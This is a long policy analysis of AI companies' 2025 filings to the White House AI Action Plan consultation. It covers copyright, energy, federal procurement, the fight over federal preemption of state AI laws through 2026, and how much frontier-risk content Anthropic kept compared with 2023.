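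OpenAI didn't supply that figure either, and another part of its filing makes a sudden defeat look less likely. Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into training and running it. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold cut in resources lowers intelligence by about the same amount. If data works like the other resources, losing half of it would be a limited setback, and companies could make up some of the loss with more computing power. Losing nearly all of it would be much worse. The argument therefore depends on a very large loss, which OpenAI assumed but didn't demonstrate.

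OpenAI cited national security to support fair use for all its products, including those for ordinary business. If the worry is that the armed forces will have worse models than China's, Congress could write an exception just for models that the government uses. OpenAI was also defending a copyright suit that the *New York Times* had brought against it and Microsoft. The national security argument adds less to the case for fair use than OpenAI suggested, though none of this shows that training on copyrighted work is unlawful or unwise.

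Its actual requests were milder than its rhetoric. OpenAI wanted the government to:

- oppose foreign copyright rules that would bind American AI companies
- assess how much data those companies could get
- release more government data
- follow the lawsuits and weigh in where important principles were at risk

Meta went further and asked for an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use. Courts decide what copyright law allows, so the order would probably have done more to guide the government's own lawyers than to end the copyright cases.

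Google asked for much the same freedom in calmer terms. It defended fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, partly because they spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations, and it stressed the benefits for science. It also wanted privacy law to exempt publicly available information. Google raised the threat from China mainly when it discussed patents. It noted that the number of US patents granted to Chinese owners had grown by over 30 per cent in a year, and it asked the government to protect a procedure for challenging patents granted in error. Microsoft wanted access to government data and other publicly funded data for training.

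The final Action Plan did not directly address copyright, according to Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*. But President Trump sided with the developers in his speech introducing the plan. He derided strict copyright enforcement and suggested that it would hold American companies back in competition with China.

### Electricity and data centres

The companies agreed more about energy than about anything else. Google called a shortage of new supply the main near-term constraint on building AI infrastructure. It cited a projection that AI data centres' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026, roughly the output of 40 large nuclear reactors. It wanted faster permits for transmission lines, better connections between regional grids, and incentives for utilities to use their existing equipment more efficiently. Microsoft asked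 for quicker permits, a modern grid and more American production of grid components. Amazon emphasised nuclear projects and transmission.

OpenAI had the most ambitious list:

- a National Transmission Highway Act, modelled on the 1956 law that built the interstate roads, to expand power lines, fibre connections and gas pipelines
- "AI Economic Zones" with tax incentives and faster permits, possibly with exemptions from federal environmental review on national security grounds
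- priority orders under the Defense Production Act, so that data centres would get turbines, transformers and switchgear sooner
- tax credits, loans, a sovereign wealth fund and government promises to buy computing power, all to bring in private capital
- a "Compact for AI" among allies to share capital and supply chains

The list suits a company that needs outside funding. Lehane pointed out that data centres are expensive, especially for newcomers competing with "established hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon said it had spent more than $156 billion on its data centre infrastructure since 2011. A company that has already built that much may value a permit more than a loan guarantee.

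Giving data centres priority for scarce equipment also means that others wait longer, perhaps a hospital or a town replacing an old transformer. OpenAI did not discuss those delays. It acknowledged that a new transmission line takes ten years or more, partly because the parties have to agree whose electricity bills will go up, but it didn't suggest whose should.

### What the government should buy

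All five companies wanted federal agencies to use more AI, though they had different products in mind. OpenAI called federal use "unacceptably low" and blamed slow approvals. Cloud services for federal agencies normally go through a security programme called FedRAMP. This takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. OpenAI proposed a faster route for American companies that had a recent security audit, an outside penetration test (a simulated break-in) and a model of their own in the top 20 on a recognised benchmark. Under its proposal, agencies could also get temporary waivers and start using the services about a year earlier.

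The benchmark condition is odd because a model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test OpenAI gave as an example, has nothing to do with whether the service will keep government data safe. The condition would, however, favour companies that build leading models over those that resell them. OpenAI also asked for quicker security clearances and for money to develop custom models trained on classified data. These models would do work such as interpreting satellite images, for which there may be no commercial market.

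Google wanted agencies to buy from several suppliers and require those suppliers' systems to work together. It complained about insecure "legacy vendors" and anticompetitive licensing and bundling. It named no company, but Microsoft, which sells office software and cloud services to many of the same customers, is an obvious possible target. Google also wanted open data standards to be compulsory in government cloud contracts, one of the few places where it used the word "mandate". Such standards would help a challenger win customers from an incumbent.

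Amazon urged federal agencies to move from their own data centres to the cloud, which Amazon sells. Meta urged them to use open models wherever possible. The agencies may well have needed better software, but the companies were poor judges of which software to use.

### The safety content that remained

Most of OpenAI's remaining safety content concerned a proposed partnership with the Commerce Department, which companies would join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Officials could test models on secure government premises, help develop standards for evaluating frontier models, and share classified intelligence about cyber and CBRN threats. Companies would get an easier route to federal contracts, protection for the information they shared, and relief from state laws on frontier model security. Meyer observed that OpenAI and most other leading developers had already volunteered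 for this kind of testing under Biden, so the main change was what they would get in return.

Lehane left out the licence that OpenAI had supported in 2023 and the company's earlier concern about misalignment. He wrote that the world was approaching artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, but didn't mention that people might lose control of it. He wrote that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't", but didn't say who would set the standards or what would happen to a company that broke them.

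The only thing OpenAI proposed "requiring AI companies" to do was give public universities a meaningful amount of computing power. The security conditions in its export scheme would also be binding, and some could apply to American developers with data centres abroad. Those conditions would protect models from thieves and hostile governments but would not require anyone to find out whether a model was dangerous.

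Google kept more detail about testing, although it began by complaining that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It wanted the government to maintain its own ability to evaluate frontier models for CBRN and cyber risks, two areas where officials know things that companies don't. It wanted NIST to create voluntary evaluations, write guidelines for responsible scaling, and research safeguards such as making models harder to tamper with. For national security purchases, it recommended keeping the existing limits on how agencies use AI.

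Google's most distinctive proposal was "home government" testing. A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of scientifically rigorous tests, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. This could produce better tests, since the US government has knowledge of nuclear weapons that it could not safely share with most of its allies. It would also spare Google repeated testing abroad. The proposal would not make testing compulsory at home, but a company that wanted to sell in many countries would have a good reason to take part.

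Google supported model cards, short documents in which a developer describes a model and its limits. It called them an industry norm and opposed any broad legal requirement that would expose trade secrets or help people get around a model's protections. If a government did impose duties on high-risk systems, Google accepted that developers should give the businesses using their models enough documentation to comply. Google did not ask for this requirement, but its position seems to be the closest any of these five companies came to accepting a safety-related legal duty on developers.

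Google also wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", on the principle that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it. Exempting the developer makes sense when a bank uses a sound model carelessly, but less sense when someone uses a model to design a pathogen, because the developer decided what the model learned and which safeguards it had. By Google's own principle, the developer should be responsible for those decisions.

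Under the heading of trust and safety, Microsoft asked for laws against deepfake fraud, better cybersecurity and support for NIST. Fraud laws would mainly restrict fraudsters, and only the support for NIST has much chance of counting as safety content in the narrow sense, depending on what Microsoft wanted NIST to do. PYMNTS lists no safety request from Amazon.

In its filing on open weights, Meta (2024) argued that openness leads to "better, safer products". But by Platformer's count, the word "safety" did not appear in its 2025 filing.

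## Why did companies ask Washington to override state AI laws?

OpenAI and Google asked for preemption in 2025 because state legislators had begun to write binding rules for frontier models and Congress had not. Opposing those rules state by state is slow and expensive, and a single act of Congress could remove them all. A preemption request also shows much about how a company views oversight, because the company has to decide what, if anything, should replace the state laws. In 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership. Anthropic proposed mandatory outside evaluation in a draft bill that leaked in October 2026, although critics thought the rest of the bill was too weak.

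### How federal preemption works

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), Congress can name the state laws it wants to displace, which lawyers call express preemption. Courts can also infer preemption from a federal law's structure and purpose. They do so when nobody could obey both the federal and state laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law, as in nuclear safety.

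Congress can also limit how much state law a federal law overrides. A savings clause protects chosen kinds of state law. A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. A company that wants the same rules in every state needs a ceiling.

A federal agency's regulation can override state law too, but the agency needs authority from Congress to issue it. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* pointed out that a president can't override state law by executive order. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote to OpenAI's filing that preempting "existing or prospective" state laws would take an act of Congress. OSTP therefore couldn't grant the request, but it could put preemption into the Action Plan and get the White House to push Congress for it.

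### SB 1047 and the 781 bills

None of the seven headed sections in OpenAI's 2023 comment was about state law, and preemption was not among the main requests from Anthropic, Microsoft or Google that year. Companies that supported federal licensing may not have needed to ask for preemption, because if Congress had set up a thorough licensing system, a court might have ruled that the system left no room for state licences, much as courts have done with nuclear safety.

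Congress set up no such system, and California tried to fill the gap. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

SB 1047 was milder than OpenAI's 2023 proposal in one important way, because it would not have required developers to get a licence before creating a model. Yet in March 2025 Lehane cited it as his example of a state rule that companies should get relief from. California's governor had vetoed the bill almost six months earlier, so Lehane was presumably worried about its successors. California enacted one of them, SB 53, in September 2025.

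Lehane's exact figure for the state AI bills introduced that year was "781 and counting". The R Street Institute had counted 741 pending bills about a week earlier, according to Meyer (2025), *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. Either number shows that legislators were very interested in AI, but neither is a good measure of the burden on OpenAI. In November 2025, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that most of the bills that were in some sense about AI would never become law, and that the vast majority of those that did would put no meaningful burden on developers (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*).

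### What OpenAI, Google and Meta requested

OpenAI wanted companies that voluntarily partnered with the federal government to receive "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane described this exchange as part of a tradition in which the private sector gives the government knowledge and access in return for relief.

OpenAI's request is narrower than the argument for it. Lehane introduced the partnership as relief from all 781 bills, but the preemption clause covers only frontier model security. Meyer's example of overlapping state bills was a pair in Texas and California about AI-powered discrimination, and OpenAI's clause probably wouldn't override a rule against biased hiring software. Read literally, the clause would leave most of Lehane's "patchwork" in place.

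Offering preemption as a benefit of membership is also unusual. A company that joined would be exempt from state rules that its non-member competitors still had to obey. Banks can similarly avoid some state laws by choosing a federal charter, but they then have a federal supervisor with legal powers over them. OpenAI's partnership was optional, and Lehane did not say how much testing a company had to accept to count as a participant. As Meyer noted, the framework would not set rules. A developer could in principle cooperate very little and still get the legal protection.

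Google called on the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported. It wanted federal legislation to displace state laws that affect frontier models, wording that could cover more laws than OpenAI's. A state privacy law can affect how a company trains a frontier model without addressing the model's security, so the reach of Google's request would depend heavily on how Congress drafted the clause.

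Meta objected to the complexity of state-level rules. Preemption would address this, but so would a group of states agreeing to pass matching laws. TechTarget named only OpenAI and Google as asking for preemption, and it isn't clear whether Microsoft and Amazon did so in their filings. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the company has held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only if it passes "a very strong federal standard".

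### The case for a single national rule

The usual argument is that complying with many different state laws would be expensive. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that leaving AI regulation to the states could produce 50 sets of rules that "all look vastly different". A start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers that a large company would hire to comply with them all. However, a start-up is also less likely to build a model large enough for a frontier safety law to cover.

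Kevin Frazier makes a better argument in Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, where he compares training AI models to raising pigs. The Supreme Court has allowed California to regulate how pigs are raised if their meat is sold there, even on farms in other states. A farmer can build separate pens for the Californian market, but an AI company can't afford 50 training runs, each lasting months, to make a different model for each state. If California changes how a company trains its model, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they had no vote on the Californian law. An article in Lawfare adds that this kind of effect on other states conflicts with the principle that one state may not legislate for another.

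This argument is persuasive for laws that dictate how to train a model, but much less so for laws about disclosure. SB 53 requires frontier developers to be open about their safety practices and protects whistleblowers, and a company can publish a safety document for California without training a second model. If New York requires a slightly different document, the company has to write another one, which is annoying but not a major expense.

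Supporters also point to national security. Federal officials have classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, and a state regulator would struggle to judge whether a model's advice about a nerve agent was dangerous. Bullock, who opposed the preemption proposals of 2025, agrees that the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI. Federal expertise is a reason to have federal tests, but it justifies removing state rules only if those tests do the same job, and under OpenAI's plan a developer could decline to take them.

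Lehane himself emphasized China, arguing that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, which would give China an advantage. He was probably right about enforcement, but the same is true of federal law, including the licence that OpenAI had supported in 2023. How much a state law helps China depends on how much it slows American developers, and Bullock found that the state AI laws then in effect imposed no significant burden.

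### What would replace the state laws?

Opponents mostly accept that Congress can override state law and sometimes should. They object that companies and their allies wanted to remove the only binding rules on frontier AI before any federal ones existed. Under Bullock's proposed test, the scope of preemption should match the scope of the new federal policy. If Congress creates federal whistleblower protections for AI workers, for example, it can reasonably displace state whistleblower laws for the same workers, but not state laws on self-driving cars.

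OpenAI's 2025 proposal does badly on this test because it would trade binding state rules for a voluntary federal programme. One possible defence is that Congress sometimes decides nobody should regulate something. Bullock gives a sensible example in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while reducing federal regulation of the same things. But the case for that law was that competition would serve passengers better than regulators had, and Lehane did not make the equivalent argument about frontier model security. His call for accountable developers suggests that somebody should have the power to hold them to account.

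Some opponents of overriding state laws think variety among the states is useful. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues that many independent regulators will find solutions that a single one would miss. He wants Congress to set a floor for existential safety, national security and cross-border harms, and to let states go further. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, also favours a strong federal floor.

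Frazier's point about training is a fair reply to Weinberg, because a state can't experiment on a frontier model without involving everyone who uses it. Bullock also concedes that an early law can lock in a bad approach. A federal floor wouldn't solve either problem. It would guarantee a minimum everywhere but let each state add its own rules, so it would not give OpenAI or Google the uniformity they wanted.

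### Congress rejects a moratorium

In May 2025, two months after the Action Plan filings, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly any law aimed at AI for ten years. This ban was far broader than OpenAI's request, and the bill included no federal AI policy to replace the state laws. An opinion piece on Fox News reported that 40 state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter opposing the ban. In an op-ed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument".

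Supporters tried to save the measure by renaming it a "temporary pause", cutting it to five years, exempting laws that apply to technology in general, and tying it to new federal broadband money. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Bullock concluded that any later version would need to include some real federal AI policy, partly because a normal bill needed at least seven Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster.

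The Action Plan, released a few weeks later, endorsed what Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a more limited version of preemption. It directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding. OSTP's regulatory reform RFI followed in September, but it covered federal rules that hinder AI. A complaint about California's laws would have fallen outside its scope, and only Congress could have given a company the preemption it wanted.

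In November, Republicans in Congress tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

### Trump turns to the courts

Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An order can't override state law by itself, so he told federal agencies to look for other ways to do it. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department met the order's deadline of 11 March. The department had set up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January to sue states over laws that interfere unconstitutionally with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations.

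This is a much weaker tool than an act of Congress. The department has to persuade a judge in each case, and few federal AI rules existed for a state law to conflict with. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray wrote that the effort was far from certain to succeed.

The order spared child safety laws, and MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that states turned to regulating companion chatbots as a safer option. The White House has also lobbied state legislatures directly. According to Just Security, its chief targets are state laws that make frontier developers report on safety or could make them liable for catastrophic harm. These are the state laws closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic recommended to NTIA in 2023.

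In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. According to an op-ed on ArcaMax, it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws "that impose undue burdens", which is a very vague standard. In *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expected Congress to prefer several targeted provisions to one broad clause, and advised companies to keep complying with state law in the meantime.

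### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

The 2026 bills were closer to what Bullock had suggested. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Be It Enacted*, an earlier proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, combined federal transparency requirements with a three-year limit on some new state laws.

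Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two representatives introduced a version of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September senators were negotiating their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

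In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). It also asked Congress to require independent safety tests of companies' most powerful models, a request similar to one it had made to NTIA three years earlier. On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

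According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

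Anthropic's draft was similar to the FRONTIER Act on preemption. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), both would displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all govern frontier AI. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that this would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

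Critics objected even more to what Anthropic offered in return. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to sell the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A state could normally respond to weak auditing by setting its own standards, but the draft would override state laws on outside evaluation, so only another act of Congress could raise the standard.

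Cimino defended Anthropic's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that preemption should be "scalpel-like", that the draft kept state whistleblower and liability law, and that some members of Congress wouldn't pass a safety bill unless it also limited regulation. The last point is the best reason to offer preemption, since a safety bill protects nobody unless it passes. Anthropic's draft at least contained a binding duty, unlike OpenAI's 2025 proposal. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had set as its own condition for preemption. He seems to be right, given that the draft's evaluators were self-certified.

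Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption language, which Cimino called "not precise enough". He said the new version would make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a stricter federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

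Amodei went further in early December. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he admitted that the draft's preemption clauses had been too broad and said that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor. If Anthropic keeps to that position, states could go beyond the federal rules on most matters, including some that its October draft would have taken away from them. Anthropic might also lose the members of Congress whom Cimino had hoped to win over, since a floor leaves states free to regulate as much as they like.

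## How much frontier-risk content did Anthropic keep in 2025?

Anthropic kept a good deal of its frontier-risk content in 2025, but mostly as work for the government. In its filing to OSTP on 6 March (Anthropic, 2025), the company asked officials to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities, and it accepted that developers might one day have to run such tests themselves. By a rough count, testing, control of models and disclosure of safety practices take up about a fifth of the filing's 3,300 words. Anthropic left out the strictest duties it had proposed in 2023, such as registering large training runs and halting the release of a dangerous model.

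### National security testing

Anthropic based its requests on a forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which it narrowed to "late 2026 or early 2027" in its public summary. It used "powerful AI" to mean a system that can match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on its own for days or weeks, do anything a person can do at a computer, and control laboratory equipment and robots. If the forecast was right, this technology would arrive while President Trump was still in office.

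Most of the frontier-risk content is under the first of the filing's six policy headings, which covers national security testing. Anthropic reported that it was concerned by how much better its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It had also tested DeepSeek's R1, which answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not consider R1 capable enough to be a direct threat, but a more capable model that refused as rarely would be a serious problem, particularly if anyone could download it.

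Anthropic asked the government to:

- keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its testing agreements with AI companies
- have NIST develop national security evaluations, working with defence and intelligence agencies and with developers
- get the classified computing facilities it needs for thorough tests
- build a team with expertise in both national security and AI

All four are jobs for officials. Only one sentence raises a possible duty on developers, saying that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers like Anthropic "should be required to test their systems for these risks". The government would first need the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. For its fuller view, Anthropic cited an earlier post, *The case for targeted regulation*, in a footnote to the word "required".

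It is hard to say when this condition would be met, because Anthropic didn't explain how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Its own results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already evidence of a sort. Much of the evidence would also come from voluntary tests, so a developer that didn't test its model for biological capabilities would produce no evidence that such tests should be required. Government testers could examine an open model such as R1 without permission, but they would need the developer's help to test a closed model before release. Anthropic also didn't say what should happen when a model does badly.

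Still, none of the other five companies seems to have gone this far. The duty would probably have been a small burden for Anthropic. Jones (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that the company had already volunteered Claude 3.5 Sonnet for American and British government testing the year before.

### Export controls and laboratory security

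Anthropic's export requests were more precise. The company asked the government to control exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for initially training a model but very good at generating text. Developers need to generate a lot of text for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. These countries would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

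The third request was about a gap in the three-tier diffusion rule. A buyer in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, without a licence, and the order didn't count towards the country's cap. A smuggler could therefore place several orders just under the limit. Anthropic wanted a lower limit but left the number to a government committee. It also asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" and more money for enforcement.

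These controls could reduce catastrophic risk if they kept dangerous models away from hostile governments, but they would not make any American developer test its models. In 2023 Anthropic suggested a chip registry as one way for regulators to check that developers were following safety standards. In 2025 it asked for chip tracking only to stop chips from reaching China, though one system could serve both purposes. Axios (2025) reported that Amodei and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, would meet congressional committees the following week to press for stronger export controls and a tough position on China.

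On laboratory security, Anthropic argued that the theft of even one frontier model could undo much of what export controls achieve, because the thief would get a model trained on chips it couldn't buy. The company asked for channels to share intelligence about threats, faster security clearances, NIST security standards for AI data centres, and encryption that protects a model's weights while the model is running. In 2023 it had wanted the government to require strict software security standards for frontier systems, but in 2025 it proposed incentives instead, through the conditions agencies set when they buy AI.

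Anthropic's last request on the security list was for the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study what requirements might ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act with a lot of independence. This request for a study is the closest the filing comes to the possibility that people lose control of an AI system.

### Energy, government adoption and economic effects

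Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by then. That is about 4 per cent of US grid capacity, according to *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a forum post summarising the filing. Under the proposal, the government would speed up permits and transmission lines, consider using existing federal funds, and look for federal land for building power plants and data centres together.

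The date was very ambitious. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed the next month, cites a projection of the same 50 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic justified the hurry on security grounds, saying that developers short of power might move training or model weights to authoritarian countries with cheap energy, where theft or coercion would be easier.

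Anthropic proposed that the administration find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work, with tax processing and Social Security backlogs among its examples. In effect, every government worker would get an AI assistant, a product Anthropic sells. Anthropic also recommended continuing to use Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, partly because the accompanying framework supported testing and evaluation.

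Under the last heading, economic effects, Anthropic mostly asked for better statistics. It wanted the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys of businesses and of how Americans use their time, and the White House to track how investment in computing power affects growth. It also asked the government to examine how AI might affect the tax base. For example, income tax receipts could fall if companies replaced many workers with AI. These three headings fill about a third of the filing and contain almost no safety content.

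### What Anthropic dropped and added after 2023

| Subject | June 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Public funding for evaluations, with NIST as a natural home | NIST evaluations, a federal expert team, and keeping the AI Safety Institute |
| Testing duty on developers | Compulsory outside red teaming before release | Compulsory testing if there is evidence of critical national security risks |
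| Large training runs | Compulsory registration | No request |
| Model above a risk threshold without adequate safeguards | Halt deployment and notify regulators | No request |
| Disclosure of tests | Compulsory | Government encouragement |
| Alignment and control | Evaluations for deception and autonomy | A study on security and control of highly agentic models |
| Chips | Possible registry to support safety rules | Tighter export limits and action against smuggling |
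| Energy | No request | 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 |

Anthropic kept its request for government testing capacity more fully than the rest of its frontier-risk content, and in some ways made it more concrete. The AI Safety Institute, which Anthropic defended in 2025, did not exist in June 2023 but was close to what Anthropic had asked for then. In both filings, the government would learn to measure the risk before requiring tests. The main difference is that a bad result could stop a release under the 2023 proposal but had no stated consequence in the 2025 one.

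Alignment almost disappeared as a subject. In 2023 Anthropic described evaluations that test models for a desire to acquire power, and it wanted more research into deception and manipulation by models. The 2025 filing uses the verb "align" only about other countries' export controls. Platformer found the word "safety" only in connection with the AI Safety Institute, so a search for that word would miss most of the filing's material on biological weapons and testing.

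Anthropic also dropped several smaller requests from 2023: a framework for reporting safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers, grants for interpretability research, and guidance on how companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. The last two would have placed no burden on Anthropic, so a wish to avoid regulation can't explain every omission.

Lack of space can't explain the omissions either, since OSTP allowed 15 pages and Anthropic used ten. NTIA's questions invited more detail on audits, but OSTP listed risk as a topic too. Anthropic could have restated its registration proposal in a paragraph but evidently chose not to.

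### The April comment on chip exports

In its 29 April comment to the Commerce Department on the diffusion rule, Anthropic supported keeping and strengthening the rule, with no pause before the 15 May compliance date. This was a firmer position than Amodei had taken that February, when, according to Jones, he said in an interview that the rule was of "less immediate concern" to him.

The comment repeats the March requests on the 1,700-chip limit, enforcement funding and agreements against smuggling, but it is more generous to middle-tier countries. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the comment, explains that countries with secure data centres could use the agreements to obtain more chips. In March, Anthropic had presented the agreements mainly as an obligation.

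Anthropic's main argument was that export controls were working. It cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training computing power about fivefold each year and Chinese developers only threefold. It also quoted DeepSeek's founder, who called the chip embargo his company's main constraint. Anthropic warned that training costs in countries limited to older chips could be ten times higher by 2027.

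Its evidence on smuggling is mixed. One example, an alleged $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek through Singapore, is clearly relevant. Another is the smuggling of 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million through a South Korean company. That is about $226 a chip, compared with more than $23,000 for an H100 at the price Anthropic implied, so these were very unlikely to be frontier AI chips. A much-repeated story about a fake pregnancy bump involved Intel computer processors. Such cases show that smugglers are inventive, but they are weak evidence of how many advanced AI chips reach China.

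One short passage covers biological and cyber risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon and made fewer mistakes in critical tasks. A footnote adds that the model still made several critical errors, which limited the help it could give. Anthropic had left that qualification out of the body of its March filing. In April it used the finding to argue for keeping the technology out of the wrong hands, but did not request evaluations. That was reasonable in a consultation on chips, but the comment therefore adds little safety content.

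Anthropic's tone had changed too. In 2023 it worried that disclosing confidential information could speed up "race dynamics" between developers or hostile states. In 2025 it wrote that the first nation to build powerful AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". This argument gives the government a strong reason to slow China down but a rather weak one to slow American companies down, even for safety.

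No response from Anthropic to OSTP's September 2025 regulatory reform RFI is readily available, though the company may have filed one. The consultation was about rules that hinder AI, so it was an awkward place to propose new ones. In December, Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, again focusing on China and computing power, but this was not a response to a consultation.

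### Anthropic's response to the finished plan

Anthropic asked for more in July than it had in March. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the day the White House released the plan, welcomed the plan's support for CAISI, faster permits and federal use of AI. But Anthropic also wanted leading developers to meet publicly verifiable standards for assessing and managing "catastrophic risks", a phrase it had not used in March. It wanted public reporting on safety tests to be required, ideally under a single national standard, whereas in March it had asked the government only to find ways to "encourage" companies to share such information.

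Anthropic added that leading developers already had voluntary safety frameworks, and that it had turned on stronger protections against CBRN misuse for its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It meant these examples to show that the requirements would be affordable, but they also suggest that the requirements would mostly have written existing practice into law.

The post also praised the plan for backing research into interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. The White House was therefore willing to support some safety research that Anthropic's March filing hadn't requested. Anthropic may have been more cautious than it needed to be, at least about research, though there is no sign that officials would have accepted compulsory registration.

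The administration restricted the H20 chip in April, as Anthropic wanted, but had reversed the decision by July. Anthropic objected that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory. This speed limits how much computing power a model can use while it works through a problem.

### An exception among companies, or the least it could do?

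Researchers at Harvard who studied the companies' submissions regarded Anthropic as the exception among the large firms. Mowshowitz was much less impressed, and in *AI #107* he called the filing a "least you can do" agenda. He argued that nearly all its requests were "free actions" because they imposed no costs or requirements on anyone outside the government, and that only the export controls involved a real trade-off. He noted that the testing proposals didn't even include asking developers to tell officials when they were training a frontier model.

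He supported almost everything Anthropic proposed and took no position on the rest, the H20 and the exact chip limit. But he thought the proposals were too modest for a company that expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within about two years, with all the dangers that implied, and that it should have been ready to ask for painful measures. A week later, in *OpenAI #11*, he wrote that he especially disliked how aggressively the filing had sidelined existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

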